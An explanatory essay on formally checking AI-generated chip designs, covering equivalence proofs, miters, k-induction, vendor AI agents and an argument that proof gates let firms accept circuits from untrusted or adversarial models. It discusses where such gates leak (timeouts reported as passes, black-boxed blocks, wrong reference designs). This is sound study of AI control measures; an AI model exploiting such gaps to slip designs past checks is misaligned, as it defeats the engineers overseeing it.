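# Formal Equivalence and Property Checking of AI-Generated Hardware Designs

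## How a chip is designed, and the case for gating AI-written designs

Formal equivalence checking and property checking are ways to prove facts about digital circuits. An equivalence checker takes two designs and either proves that they give the same outputs for all inputs or produces an input on which they differ. A property checker takes one design and a precise statement about its behavior, such as that a buffer never overflows, and either proves the statement or produces a sequence of inputs that violates it. Chip companies relied on both kinds of tool long before language models were used to write circuits.

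Language models now write circuits, or parts of them, which gives the old verification tools a new use. In most fields where AI produces work, somebody has to judge the result by reading it or trying it out. A chip company could, in principle, reject every machine-written circuit that lacks a proof. Requiring an AI's output to pass a check before anyone uses it is called gating. Whether gating by proof already works in chip design depends on what the proofs cover, which is easiest to see by following one very small circuit through the whole process.

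### From a sentence to a circuit

A counter that runs from 0 to 9 and starts again, such as one that drives a digit of a clock display, can be specified in a few sentences of English. After a reset, the output is 0. On every clock tick while the enable input is high, the output goes up by one, and from 9 it returns to 0. While enable is low, the output stays the same. An architect writes this specification, along with targets for speed, power and area. At this stage only other people can check it, by reading and discussing it. They might notice, for example, that it has no rule for the case where reset and enable are high together.

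A design engineer, or now a language model, turns the English into register-transfer level code (RTL), a description of the circuit as registers and the logic that updates them on each tick. In the language Verilog the counter takes about ten lines:

```verilog
module counter (input clk, input rst, input en,
                output reg [3:0] count);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst)
      count <= 4'd0;
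    else if (en && count == 4'd9)
      count <= 4'd0;
    else if (en)
      count <= count + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

Here `count` is a register, four bits of storage that keep their value until the next clock tick. The clock is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and `posedge clk` refers to the moment it rises from 0 to 1. The reset signal, `rst`, sets the register to a known value, because a real register holds an arbitrary value when the power comes on.

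The rest of the block is combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on its current inputs. It consists of an adder, a comparison with nine and some selection between the results. A circuit that also contains registers is sequential, and its output also depends on what happened earlier. The counter's combinational part computes the next value from six bits, the four bits of `count` plus `rst` and `en`. Six bits have 64 combinations, so a table of 64 rows, looked up once per tick, captures the entire behavior.

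The code also specifies two behaviors that the English left open. Reset takes priority over enable because the code checks it first. If `count` ever held a value from 10 to 15, it would count up to 15 and wrap around to 0, although it never reaches those values after a reset.

### Testing and proving

Engineers check the RTL in two ways. The older and more common one is simulation. A verification engineer writes a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a software model of the circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For the counter, the testbench might apply a reset, hold enable high for some ticks and check that the outputs are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose the designer had typed 10 instead of 9 in the comparison. The correct and incorrect circuits both count from 0 to 9, so a test that stops after nine enabled ticks passes both. A tenth tick exposes the mistake. The tenth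 tick is an obvious thing to test in a counter, but a block with a few hundred bits of storage can be in far more states than any test can visit, and the inputs that would expose a mistake may be very hard to guess.

Engineers therefore track coverage, the share of situations on a prepared list that the tests have exercised. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulation remains the dominant verification method. It cites a 2024 industry survey in which the average chip project had more than 14 verification engineers at its peak, compared with roughly 12 design engineers, and the designers spent about half their time on verification. The paper estimates that verification accounts for 60 to 70 percent of development cost and schedule.

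The other kind of check is formal proof, which covers every case without running each one. For example, a reset sets `count` to 0, and no tick takes it from a value between 0 and 9 to a value above 9. Together, these facts prove that `count` never exceeds 9 after a reset, however long the counter runs.

Tools find such arguments by turning them into Boolean formulas, made of AND, OR and NOT over variables that are true or false, and passing the formulas to a SAT solver. A SAT solver is a program that finds an assignment making a formula true, or proves that none exists. The lowest bit of the counter shows how this works. A good implementation of that bit needs only one small expression:

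next bit = (NOT `rst`) AND (bit XOR `en`)

where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The RTL arrives at the same bit by a longer route, through the comparison with nine and the addition. To compare the two, a tool writes each as a formula over the six bits and builds a further formula that is true exactly when the results differ. The solver then searches for an assignment that makes this last formula true. None exists, so the two agree in all 64 cases. If someone had put an OR where the XOR belongs, the solver would return an assignment such as `rst` = 0, `en` = 1, `count` = 1. On that input the RTL gives 0 and the faulty circuit gives 1, which an engineer can confirm by replaying it in a simulator.

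A simulator can check a circuit with six input bits by trying all 64 combinations. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, and a simulator trying a billion combinations a second would need almost 600 years to test them all. A solver can avoid most of that work, because once a few values contradict the formula, it discards every combination that contains them. How well this works depends heavily on the circuit, and on some circuits it works badly.

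### From netlist to tape-out

Once the RTL looks right, a synthesis tool turns it into a netlist, the list of logic gates and wires that implements it. The counter becomes four one-bit storage cells and perhaps a dozen gates, all from a catalog of ready-made cells for the factory's process. No one reads the netlist of a large design. An equivalence checker compares it with the RTL, using the kind of question just described.

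The next step is layout, in which software places every cell, builds the network that distributes the clock, and routes the wires through layers of metal. The concerns at this stage are physical, as are most of the checks that Zheng and colleagues list. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path and compares the total with the time between clock ticks. If the counter's adder is too slow, the register stores a wrong value even though the logic is right. Design-rule checking tests the drawn shapes against the factory's limits on width and spacing. Layout-versus-schematic checking extracts a circuit from the shapes and compares it with the netlist. Further analyses cover power and signal integrity.

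Together, these checks make up signoff, which a design must pass before the company sends the finished layout for manufacture, a step called tape-out. When the chips come back, engineers test them in a laboratory, and a serious bug found there may force a respin, another costly round of manufacturing.

From RTL onward, a tool can compare each new description of the circuit with the one before it, first the netlist with the RTL and then the layout with the netlist. No equivalence checker accepts an English specification as input, so checking the RTL against the specification depends on tests and properties that somebody has to think of.

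### What AI writes in 2026

Engineers first used machine learning in this process for optimization. DSO.ai, which Synopsys released in 2020, uses reinforcement learning to search for better settings for existing design tools, and engineers have used it in more than 100 production tape-outs. Language models later began writing the code itself, and researchers now score them on sets of Verilog problems. In 2026, the three companies that dominate chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all released agents, which are language models that plan a task, call other software and act on the results.

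Cadence launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent on February 10. The agent generates RTL, writes testbenches and test plans, runs the tests and fixes any bugs they find. According to the Finnish electronics outlet ETN, it doesn't replace any of Cadence's existing tools, but splits a job into parts and calls the right tool for each. Cadence presents it as a response to heavy demand for chips and a shortage of skilled engineers, according to Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026).

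In March, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated a workflow built on its AgentEngineer technology. According to Electronics Media's *Synopsys Outlines Vision for Engineering the Future*, the agents generate RTL from English and formal specifications, run lint (a scan of the code for suspicious constructions), write testbenches for individual units, and rerun the verification tools until the results meet the targets. These steps follow the first half of the process above.

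Siemens's Questa One toolkit has five agents, one each for writing RTL, running lint, finding errors where signals pass between parts of a chip that run on different clocks, planning verification and debugging, according to Verdict. Siemens says designers review the results and approve each step of the verification plan. Siemens (2026) announced in March that a broader product, the Fuse EDA AI Agent, covers the process from the first design idea to manufacturing signoff. The agent tries to fix the layout rule violations reported by Calibre, the company's long-established checker.

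In all these products, a model proposes something, an existing deterministic tool (one that always gives the same answer for the same input) checks it, and the model tries again if the tool rejects it. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) names Cadence's Xcelium and Jasper, Siemens's Questa and Calibre, and Synopsys's Fusion Compiler among these tools. Jasper is a formal tool that can prove a property for all inputs, whereas Xcelium is a simulator, so a design that passes in Xcelium has passed only the tests that a person or an agent wrote for it. Cadence's most striking figure, a verification loop cut from five weeks to less than a day, comes from engineers whose agents ran hundreds of Xcelium simulations.

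The companies or their customers supplied all the published speed-up figures. Tom's Hardware collected most of those below, and Tenstorrent's figure comes from a Cadence release reprinted by CIMdata.

| Product | Claim | What the claim compares | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence ChipStack | Over 40 times faster | One loop of checking RTL, at Nvidia | Not stated |
| Cadence ChipStack | Up to 10 times | Front-end design and verification tasks | Cadence |
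| Cadence ChipStack | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort at Altera | Altera, in Cadence's release |
| Cadence ChipStack | Up to 4 times less time | Formal verification of three blocks over three months | Tenstorrent, in Cadence's release |
| Synopsys AgentEngineer | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified RTL, against a team's four to six months | Synopsys |
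| Synopsys AgentEngineer | Up to 50 times, and 20% more coverage | Time to validated RTL, against Synopsys's own flow without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys AgentEngineer | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL at Fujitsu | Fujitsu, in Synopsys's release |

The baselines differ too much to rank the products usefully by these numbers. The 50-fold figure comes from a July release by Synopsys (2026) about work with Nvidia. The chipmaker AMD, the only evaluator Synopsys named that month, has published an endorsement but no analysis. The figures also measure speed rather than correctness, and none is a count of the bugs the agents missed.

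The autonomy levels need the same caution. Cadence and Synopsys each grade their agents on their own scale from 1 to 5, and Siemens uses no numbers. Cadence claimed Level 5 in June, but its strategy director Rob Knoth told Tom's Hardware that this was a "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys also claims the top level but keeps people at the important approval points. Its agents were still in customer trials in late September, with general availability planned for the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. In the same article, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that AI had cut the work of moving a standard cell library to a new process from ten months for eight engineers to a single night, but that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having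 AI design a whole GPU.

Two details in that account matter for gating. First, when a test fails, one Synopsys agent reads the logs, forms a hypothesis about the cause and rewrites part of the RTL to "prove" the bug is gone. "Prove" seems to be used informally here, to mean that the failing case no longer fails. Second, no vendor has yet explained when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer.

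### The argument for gating, in five premises

Tools already check a design between the model's proposal and the finished chip. This suggests that a chip company could accept circuits even from a model it does not trust at all, provided that no circuit moves forward without passing the checks. This claim rests on five premises.

1. *The output is a complete formal object.* RTL and netlists have a defined meaning, so the file alone determines what the circuit does on every tick. Anyone can derive the counter's 64-row table from its ten lines without knowing who wrote them or why. Medical advice or a business plan has no such table.

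2. *There is something trusted to check it against.* This may be a reference design: trusted RTL, a trusted netlist or a trusted C++ model of the same function. If an AI system rearranges the counter to save a few gates, the old counter is the reference. For a block with no predecessor, a set of properties written by engineers has to take that place.

3. *The checkers are sound, automatic and able to handle real sizes.* A sound checker never reports a proof of something false. An automatic one needs no mathematician to guide it through each step, which is what would let a company run it on every version that an agent turns out overnight. Real sizes means blocks from commercial chips, with thousands of registers where the counter has four.

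4. *Other checks catch what functional proofs miss.* A proof that the netlist matches the counter's RTL contains no information about whether the sum arrives before the next tick, or whether two wires run too close together. Timing analysis, design-rule checking and power analysis exist for those questions, and they apply whoever wrote the design.

5. *The industry already insists on the checks, because failed chips are expensive.* Zheng and colleagues describe the consequences of a defect that reaches the factory as respins, delays and heavy financial losses. If that is right, gating needs no new law and little persuasion, since companies would run the same checks on a human's design.

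It follows that the model does not need to be trustworthy. A careless model, or even one that works against its users, could waste the company's time with bad proposals but could not get a bad circuit through. This conclusion is much of what makes the argument interesting for AI safety, since it would make chip design a working example of a safeguard that people mostly discuss in the abstract.

### Where the argument comes from

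The abstract case for gating builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. This is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys certain rules, so the recipient can check the proof regardless of who wrote the code. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a safety program for advanced AI on this idea. A proof may be extremely hard to find yet easy to check, and one proof checker the paper cites, for the mathematical language Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python. Even a very capable AI system cannot produce a valid proof of something false. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let the AI write both the code and the proof, keep the checker out of its control, and have people write the specification with AI assistance.

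*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) turned the idea into a general architecture with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which certifies that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The verifier has to approve each output before that output can affect the world, a role that people in the field often call a gatekeeper. The paper credits this division of work to Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, which separates specifying, solving and checking, and traces the three-part structure as far back as a problem-solving program of 1961.

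Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. A fixed set of standard tests is at level 2, randomized testing at level 3, and formal proof at level 9. They want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. On this scale, simulation with random inputs is six levels below an equivalence proof, even though both are deterministic tools that return a pass or a fail.

Both papers mention hardware, but neither uses the gating of AI-written chip designs as an example. The closest Tegmark and Omohundro come is a remark that by 2000 engineers routinely used SAT solvers and related tools to check chip designs and critical software. Their main interest in hardware is what they call provably compliant hardware, physical devices that enforce rules, such as a GPU that will not run code without a proof. They also discuss a chip backdoor that works through a hidden capacitor, as a reason to make hardware easier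 to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues include hardware in the title of one worked example, the verified rebuilding of buggy infrastructure to defend against cyberattack, but the AI system in that example is a software engineer that replaces old code. Their example of translating a program from one language to another is closer, because its specification is that the new program be equivalent to the old one. With RTL and a netlist in place of the two programs, the example describes equivalence checking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions and includes building verification chains "from the hardware level upward", but it also treats hardware as the foundation under an AI system rather than as something the system has written.

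The five-premise argument about chips is therefore a reconstruction, though the papers supply general versions of three premises. Both papers require a trusted specification and a sound checker, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, which resembles the premise that other checks catch what functional proofs miss. The premise that a circuit description is a complete formal object comes from how hardware languages work, and the premise that the cost of failure already enforces the checks comes from how the industry works.

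The chip version also requires trusting a larger program than Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme does. Their scheme has the AI system supply a proof, which a tiny program then checks. In a chip company, the AI system supplies only the design, and a large commercial tool both searches for the proof and reports the result.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his contributions to their paper, is a sceptic of the wider program. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* mainly criticizes proposals to prove things about the physical and biological world. He argues that guaranteeing the effects of a DNA sequence would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favors using AI to build formally verified tools and software, as long as nobody offers it as a substitute for work on AI safety, but he thinks that restricting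 AI to such work instead of building generally capable systems would be uncompetitive. Checking that a netlist matches its RTL falls within the work he favors. Dalrymple and colleagues need a world model because most of the harms they worry about depend on what happens after the AI system acts. Checking that two versions of a counter are equivalent doesn't require one, because equivalence is a relation between inputs and outputs and all 64 cases can be checked.

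## Proving that two circuits behave the same

For combinational circuits, equivalence has a one-line definition. If f and g are the output functions of two circuits with the same n input bits, the circuits are equivalent when

f(x) = g(x) for every x in {0, 1}ⁿ

Under this definition, two circuits that differ on one input combination out of billions are not equivalent, even if that combination would never come up in use.

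In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) label the three possible results of a check equivalent, not equivalent and unknown. "Unknown" includes timeouts. Tang and colleagues point out that WolFEx, an earlier tool for reconstructing RTL from netlists, returns "true" if its checker has found no mismatch by the time limit, even though that doesn't prove the circuits equivalent. A company that requires proof of equivalence before accepting a design has to treat "unknown" as a rejection.

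### The miter

Here are two ways to compute whether at least two of three bits are 1:

f = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

g = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

The second version uses four two-input logic gates, one fewer than the first. To compare them, a tool feeds the same a, b and c to both circuits and joins the two outputs with an XOR gate. The combined circuit is called a miter, and its output m is 1 exactly when f and g differ. If the designs have many outputs, the tool uses one XOR per pair of corresponding outputs and ORs the results.

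The SAT solver searches for values of a, b and c that make the outputs differ, which sets m to 1. The tool gives every wire a variable and describes each logic gate with a few clauses. For p = a AND b, the clauses are (NOT p OR a), (NOT p OR b) and (p OR NOT a OR NOT b), which are all true only when p equals a AND b. A last clause requires m = 1.

Suppose the solver tries a = 1 and b = 1. The clauses then force both f and g to 1, so m is 0, and the solver can drop this case without choosing c. If a and b are both 0, f and g are both 0. If a and b differ, f and g both equal c. These cases cover every input, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the circuits are equivalent. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) states that an unsatisfiable result establishes equivalence "for the gate encoding". The proof would therefore not cover a mistake in translating the circuits into clauses.

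If someone replaces the XOR in g with an AND, the solver returns a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. If someone replaces it with an OR, the circuits remain equivalent, because XOR and OR differ only when a and b are both 1, and in that case the output is 1 either way. A person comparing the two expressions might mistake the OR for a bug.

Real mismatches can be much narrower. In one of Tang and colleagues' test cases, a language model was reconstructing a circuit's RTL, and a candidate failed the equivalence check. Probing showed that the original circuit stored the sum of two operands as a signed 10-bit number, so a sum of 511 stayed 511 but a sum of 512 became −512. A test with no sums above 511 would not have revealed the difference. The model corrected the RTL, and the new version passed.

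### Matching points inside the circuits

The function above also computes the carry in binary addition. An adder for two 32-bit numbers can chain 32 such circuits, each taking two input bits and the carry from the previous position. Suppose one adder uses f throughout and another uses g. Simulating all combinations of the 64 input bits would take centuries, and a solver that compares only the final outputs may also take a long time.

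But the two adders also compute the same carry at every position. A tool can prove that the carries out of the first position match and then merge the two wires into one. The two circuits at the second position then have the same three inputs, so the eight-row comparison above already proves that they match. The whole proof takes 32 such comparisons, with at most 256 cases in total instead of 2⁶⁴.

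The tool has to find these matching points by itself. *ReVEAL* (2025), a paper on verifying multipliers, outlines a common method, SAT sweeping. The tool simulates both circuits on some inputs and collects pairs of wires whose values never differed. This takes little compute but doesn't prove that the wires are equal, so the tool then works from the inputs towards the outputs, checks each candidate pair with a small miter, and merges the pairs it proves equal.

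Sweeping works well when the designs have a similar structure, but synthesis reorganizes logic to save area or delay and may leave few corresponding wires. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies XOR-heavy logic as a second obstacle. A single 0 input determines an AND gate's output, but an XOR gate's output is unknown until every input has a value, so the solver can infer little from a partial assignment. Multipliers are the best-known hard case.

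Zhu and colleagues rewrote both sides of the miter together as networks of small lookup tables, chosen to keep corresponding wires visible. They tested this on industrial and public circuits with a limit of one hour per problem. The average time for Kissat, a leading SAT solver, fell from 494 seconds to 42, including a penalty for unsolved problems. Another solver, CSAT, solved 996 problems, up from 373. The circuits were the same in both runs, so much of the difficulty came from how the problem was encoded.

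### Pairing registers, and where it breaks

Most designs are sequential, but combinational equivalence checking only has to reason about a single clock cycle because it pairs each register in one design with a register in the other. The tool treats each pair's current value as a free input shared by both designs, then checks that both designs produce the same outputs and the same next value for each pair. If they do, and the registers start out equal, the designs always agree, since equal values in one cycle lead to equal values in the next. This method suits comparing RTL with its netlist because ordinary synthesis leaves the registers in place.

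The shortcut can reject circuits that behave the same. For example, the counter from 0 to 9 compares all four bits of `count` with nine. Nine is the only value in that range whose highest and lowest bits are both 1, so a smaller circuit could test just those two bits and behave identically after a reset. A combinational checker would still reject it, because the checker allows any stored value, including 11, which neither circuit ever reaches. From 11, the original goes to 12 and the smaller circuit returns to 0, so the checker would report `count` = 11 as a counterexample.

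Other changes leave no sensible pairs of registers to match. Retiming moves registers across logic to balance the delays. In an example from *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026), two registers a and b feed an AND gate, and retiming replaces them with a single register c that stores a AND b. Extra pipeline stages split a long computation over more ticks, so the results come out later. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014), an account of such checks on Intel graphics designs, explains that engineers then have to state the delay of each version so that the tool compares the right ticks. Two versions can also number their internal states differently.

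Clock gating saves power by stopping a register's clock when the register has nothing useful to store. The register then keeps its old value at times when the original circuit would have loaded a new one that nothing reads.

Language models already make such changes. Chang, Kim and Shin (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, use four agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, each with its own technique for saving clock power. They illustrate one technique on a multiplier that adds shifted copies of a number. The original design stores the number in a register and shifts the register at every step. The rewritten design keeps the register unchanged and shifts the value as it adds it, so the register's clock can stay off for most of the multiplication. Both designs compute the same product, but the register, which has the same name in each, holds different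 values in the two designs for most of the calculation. *AUTOGATE* (2026) gives its agents templates for similar rewrites, such as loading a register only while an enable signal is high.

Sequential equivalence checking handles these cases. Seufert and Scholl define a sequential miter as a circuit that contains all the registers of both designs, feeds them the same inputs, and outputs 1 whenever their outputs differ. The designs are equivalent if this output stays at 0 for every input sequence. A solver can't try every sequence, because sequences can be arbitrarily long.

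### A count to three, written twice

A small circuit repeatedly counts three ticks and outputs 1 on the third. One version stores the count in binary, in the bits `b1` and `b0`, and outputs `b1`. The other uses one-hot encoding, which gives each state its own bit (`h2`, `h1` and `h0`), and outputs `h2`.

| Tick after reset | Binary `b1 b0` | One-hot `h2 h1 h0` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 001 | 0 |
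| 1 | 01 | 010 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 001 | 0 |

On each tick, the binary version sets `b1` to the old `b0`, and `b0` to NOT (old `b1` OR old `b0`). The one-hot version rotates its three bits one place to the left. The binary version's two registers cannot be paired one-to-one with the one-hot version's three, so combinational checking cannot be used.

A proof by induction would have to show that the outputs agree after a reset, and that if they agree on one tick, they also agree on the next. The second part fails. If the binary version holds 00 and the one-hot version holds 010, both outputs are 0. After a tick they hold 01 and 100, and the outputs are 0 and 1. The circuits never reach this combination, because after a reset the one-hot version holds 010 only when the binary version holds 01, but assuming only that the outputs agree does not exclude it.

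The repair is to assume and prove something stronger. The outputs agree when `h2` = `b1`. The new `h2` is the old `h1`, and the new `b1` is the old `b0`, so the outputs will agree on the next tick only if `h1` = `b0` now. Adding that to the assumption creates a new obligation, since it too has to survive a tick, and it does so only if `h0` = NOT (`b1` OR `b0`). For this to survive in turn, `b1` and `b0` must not both be 1. The chain ends there, because the binary version never produces 11, whatever it held before. The complete list is:

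`h2` = `b1`; `h1` = `b0`; `h0` = NOT (`b1` OR `b0`); NOT (`b1` AND `b0`)

The two versions have five bits between them and therefore 32 joint states, of which only the three in the table satisfy the whole list. Such a list is an inductive invariant. Seufert and Scholl give the three conditions that it must meet, where I describes the starting state, P is the claim that the outputs agree, and T relates the state before a tick to the state after it:

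I ⇒ INV

INV ⇒ P

INV ∧ T ⇒ INV′

In words, the invariant holds at the start, the outputs agree wherever it holds, and if it holds before a tick, it holds afterwards (the prime marks the state after the tick). Each condition is a SAT question about at most one tick, however long the circuit runs. Checking a proposed invariant is therefore about as hard as combinational equivalence checking, but finding one can be far harder. Sequential equivalence is PSPACE-complete in general, and theorists believe such problems are much harder than combinational equivalence checking.

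Tools can search for invariants in roughly the way the list above was built. The algorithm IC3 starts from a bad state, looks for states that could lead to it, and records a general fact each time it shows that one of them is unreachable. Seufert and Scholl speed this up by simulating both designs, collecting signals that always seem to match, and using these matches as candidate parts of the invariant. A wrong candidate wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the tool has to prove or discard every candidate before it reports equivalence.

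### Remembering more ticks

The other remedy, k-induction, keeps the weak claim but assumes it for k ticks in a row. The tool must show that if the outputs have agreed for k ticks in a row, they agree on the next one. It must also check that they agree for the first k ticks after a reset. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1.

For the two counters, k = 2 fails because the one-hot version could hold 000, which produces 0 forever and agrees with the binary version for two ticks after the latter passes through 00. With k = 3 there is still one way to fail:

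| Tick | Binary | One-hot | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 110 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 101 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 011 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 | 01 | 110 | 0 and 1 |

With k = 4, the proof succeeds. The one-hot version repeats its outputs every three ticks, whatever state it starts in. The binary version does the same unless it starts from 11. In that case its first four outputs are 1, 1, 0, 0, which cannot match a sequence that repeats every three ticks. Nobody had to find an invariant, but the solver had to handle several ticks at once.

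This no longer works if the counters have an enable input, as real counters usually do. While enable is low, both versions keep their values. They could stay in the mismatched state from before, 00 and 010, for any number of ticks with equal outputs, and then their outputs would differ as soon as enable goes high. No value of k is therefore large enough.

The solution is to consider only paths on which no state repeats. *Pragmatic Formal Verification of Sequential Error Detection and Correction Codes* (2024) explains that this is enough because a circuit has finitely many states, so the induction step always becomes provable at some length. For the counters, k = 4 works again, because a path that waits with enable low repeats a state and is excluded. The invariant needs no change, because a clock tick that leaves the state unchanged cannot break it.

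Some tools omit this restriction for speed. Seufert and Scholl construct a retimed circuit on which k-induction never finishes without it. They also compared their tool with scorr, a widely used routine in the open-source system ABC. On three circuits, scorr matched between 6 and 51 percent of the signals, while their own tool matched all of them. They suggest the missing restriction as one possible reason for the difference.

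### What counts as the start

The proofs above assumed that a reset puts both counters into known states. Definitions of sequential equivalence differ on this assumption, so two circuits can be equivalent under one definition but not under another.

Seufert and Scholl give every register a fixed initial value and compare the designs from that state. Under this definition, the two counters are equivalent. Changing a design may also require changing its initial values, and sometimes no suitable value exists. For example, if retiming merges a register that starts at 0 with one that starts at 1, no starting value for the merged register matches both.

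Carl Pixley's 1992 paper *A theory and implementation of sequential hardware equivalence*, which KiranKumar and colleagues cite for the technique, does not assume a known initial state. It defines two designs as equivalent if some input sequence brings them, from any pair of power-on states, into states from which they behave identically. If the counters have a reset input, one tick of reset is such a sequence. Without a reset input, they are not equivalent by this definition, because the binary version recovers from any value, including 11, but the one-hot version stays at 000 if it powers up there and never outputs a 1.

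Many real designs reset only some of their registers. A formal tool may let a register without a reset start as either 0 or 1, and may then report a difference between a design and an exact copy of itself. The Intel engineers therefore first set all such registers to 0 in both designs and require the equivalence check to pass. They then remove the restriction and look at which unknown values reach the outputs.

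Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *NotSoTiny* when they built an automatic checking flow on Yosys, an open-source hardware toolkit. Their flow uses k-induction with k = 30 and assumes that both designs start from comparable reset states. As a filter, they checked each of 3,062 reference modules against itself, and only 1,114 passed. Two copies of a module can't behave differently if they start in the same state, so the failures probably reflect the general-purpose script and its assumptions more than bugs in the modules. An untuned flow used as a gate may therefore reject many correct designs.

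### Sizes and run times

Chip companies publish few figures for this kind of check, and the more recent figures come from academic groups. Only Chang and colleagues combine a language model with a commercial sequential checker, Siemens's SLEC-Pro.

| Source | What the tool compared | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KiranKumar and colleagues | Graphics arithmetic at Intel, against a version already proved correct | Not stated | Under 1 hour on one machine |
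| Chang and colleagues | Five open designs after rewriting by agents | 530 to 2,643 one-bit registers | Up to 84 minutes for a whole rewriting run |
| Seufert and Scholl | 21 open circuits after retiming only | Not stated | Under a second to about 22 minutes |
| Seufert and Scholl | 310 equivalence problems from earlier work | Not stated | Under 20 seconds each |

Intel's earlier method took three to five days to prove every operation from scratch. The later method saved time by using the proved version as the reference, so the tool only had to show that the design's behavior had not changed.

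The largest design by logic in Chang and colleagues' set, a RISC-V processor core, has about 15,000 cells and 2,319 one-bit registers. That is within the range of thousands of registers that gating would need to handle for commercial blocks, but far smaller than a full chip. Their flow is close to a small-scale version of gating. An agent submits a rewrite, and the flow accepts it only if SLEC-Pro proves it equivalent to the original and it saves power while staying within area and timing limits. If a check fails, the agent receives the error messages, and after ten submissions without success the flow discards that agent's changes. The rewrites cut power by 23.6 percent on average, against 4.1 percent for a commercial optimization tool. The flow also rejected some of the commercial tool's rewrites because SLEC-Pro could not verify them, as a gate should when equivalence is unknown.

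How hard it is to prove two circuits equivalent can depend more on how much the rewrite changed than on the circuit's size. Seufert and Scholl's tool solved every test circuit that had only been retimed. When ordinary logic restructuring followed the retiming, the tool ran out of time or memory on several circuits, including a PCI bridge that ABC's sequential checker also failed to solve. Checks could fail the same way when an agent makes several kinds of change in one submission.

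Engineers divide the check of a larger design into smaller proofs. KiranKumar and colleagues prove big blocks separately, then replace them with black boxes, whose contents the tool ignores, when they check the whole design. They also prove that intermediate points match and use these matches in later proofs, much as a sweeping tool does. They warn that an engineer may hide a block that the change affected in a black box.

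When Seufert and Scholl's tool proves two circuits equivalent, it outputs the invariant as a certificate. A separate program can then test the three conditions without repeating the search, so a company can rely less on the tool itself. All but three of these tests took less than 10 seconds, and the longest took about seven and a half minutes. Such certificates bring chip checking closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, in which only a small proof checker needs to be trusted. ABC's sequential checker is faster on many of the circuits but produces no such certificate. Commercial tools would have to supply certificates before a chip company could work this way.

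### What the proof inherits

A successful check proves that the new design matches the reference on every clock tick, from the agreed starting state, for all inputs the engineers allowed. KiranKumar and colleagues often exclude input combinations they consider invalid to make the proof easier, but a wrong exclusion would hide a real difference. Timing still needs its own check. One of Chang and colleagues' accepted rewrites, an SD card controller, missed its timing target by 4 picoseconds after the tools built its clock network.

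The check also covers only behavior that the reference has. When Intel's engineers add a feature, they compare the new design with the old one while the feature is switched off. This proves that the rest of the design still works as before, but the new feature has no reference and must be checked another way.

The reference design can be wrong. KiranKumar and colleagues use code that earlier testing or proof has covered, so their result is only as reliable as that earlier work. Zheng and colleagues note that a proof may satisfy the available checks and still miss part of what the designers intended. For example, the mistyped counter described earlier compares `count` with 10. If an agent changed its encoding and gated its clock, a checker would correctly prove the new version equivalent to a counter that runs to 10, but it would reject a rewrite that fixed the mistake.

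## Arithmetic circuits found by machine learning

A wrong reference design is less of a worry for adders and multipliers, because arithmetic fixes the correct output for every input. Companies also have a strong reason to improve these circuits, since AI chips contain large arrays of them. Google and Nvidia have put arithmetic circuits found by machine learning into their chips.

To avoid incorrect circuits, engineers can restrict such a search to circuits that give the right answer, an approach called correctness by construction. Alternatively, they can let a model rewrite the circuit freely and check the result afterwards.

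### Adders that are correct by construction

The slow part of adding two binary numbers is working out the carries. At each position, the two input bits create a carry if both are 1, pass on any incoming carry if exactly one is 1, and stop it if both are 0. A block of neighboring positions also creates, passes on or stops a carry as a whole. When two neighboring blocks are joined, the result does whatever the higher block does, unless the higher block passes carries on, in which case it does whatever the lower block does.

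Let x ∘ y stand for this operation, with the higher block on the left. The grouping makes no difference, so (x ∘ y) ∘ z equals x ∘ (y ∘ z), because the result always comes from the highest block that does not simply pass carries on. The carry out of position i is xᵢ ∘ xᵢ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ x₀, and a circuit can compute it in many different orders. Here are two ways to find the carries for four positions:

- One at a time: y₁ = x₁ ∘ x₀, y₂ = x₂ ∘ y₁, y₃ = x₃ ∘ y₂
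- With a shortcut: y₁ = x₁ ∘ x₀, y₂ = x₂ ∘ y₁, z = x₃ ∘ x₂, y₃ = z ∘ y₁

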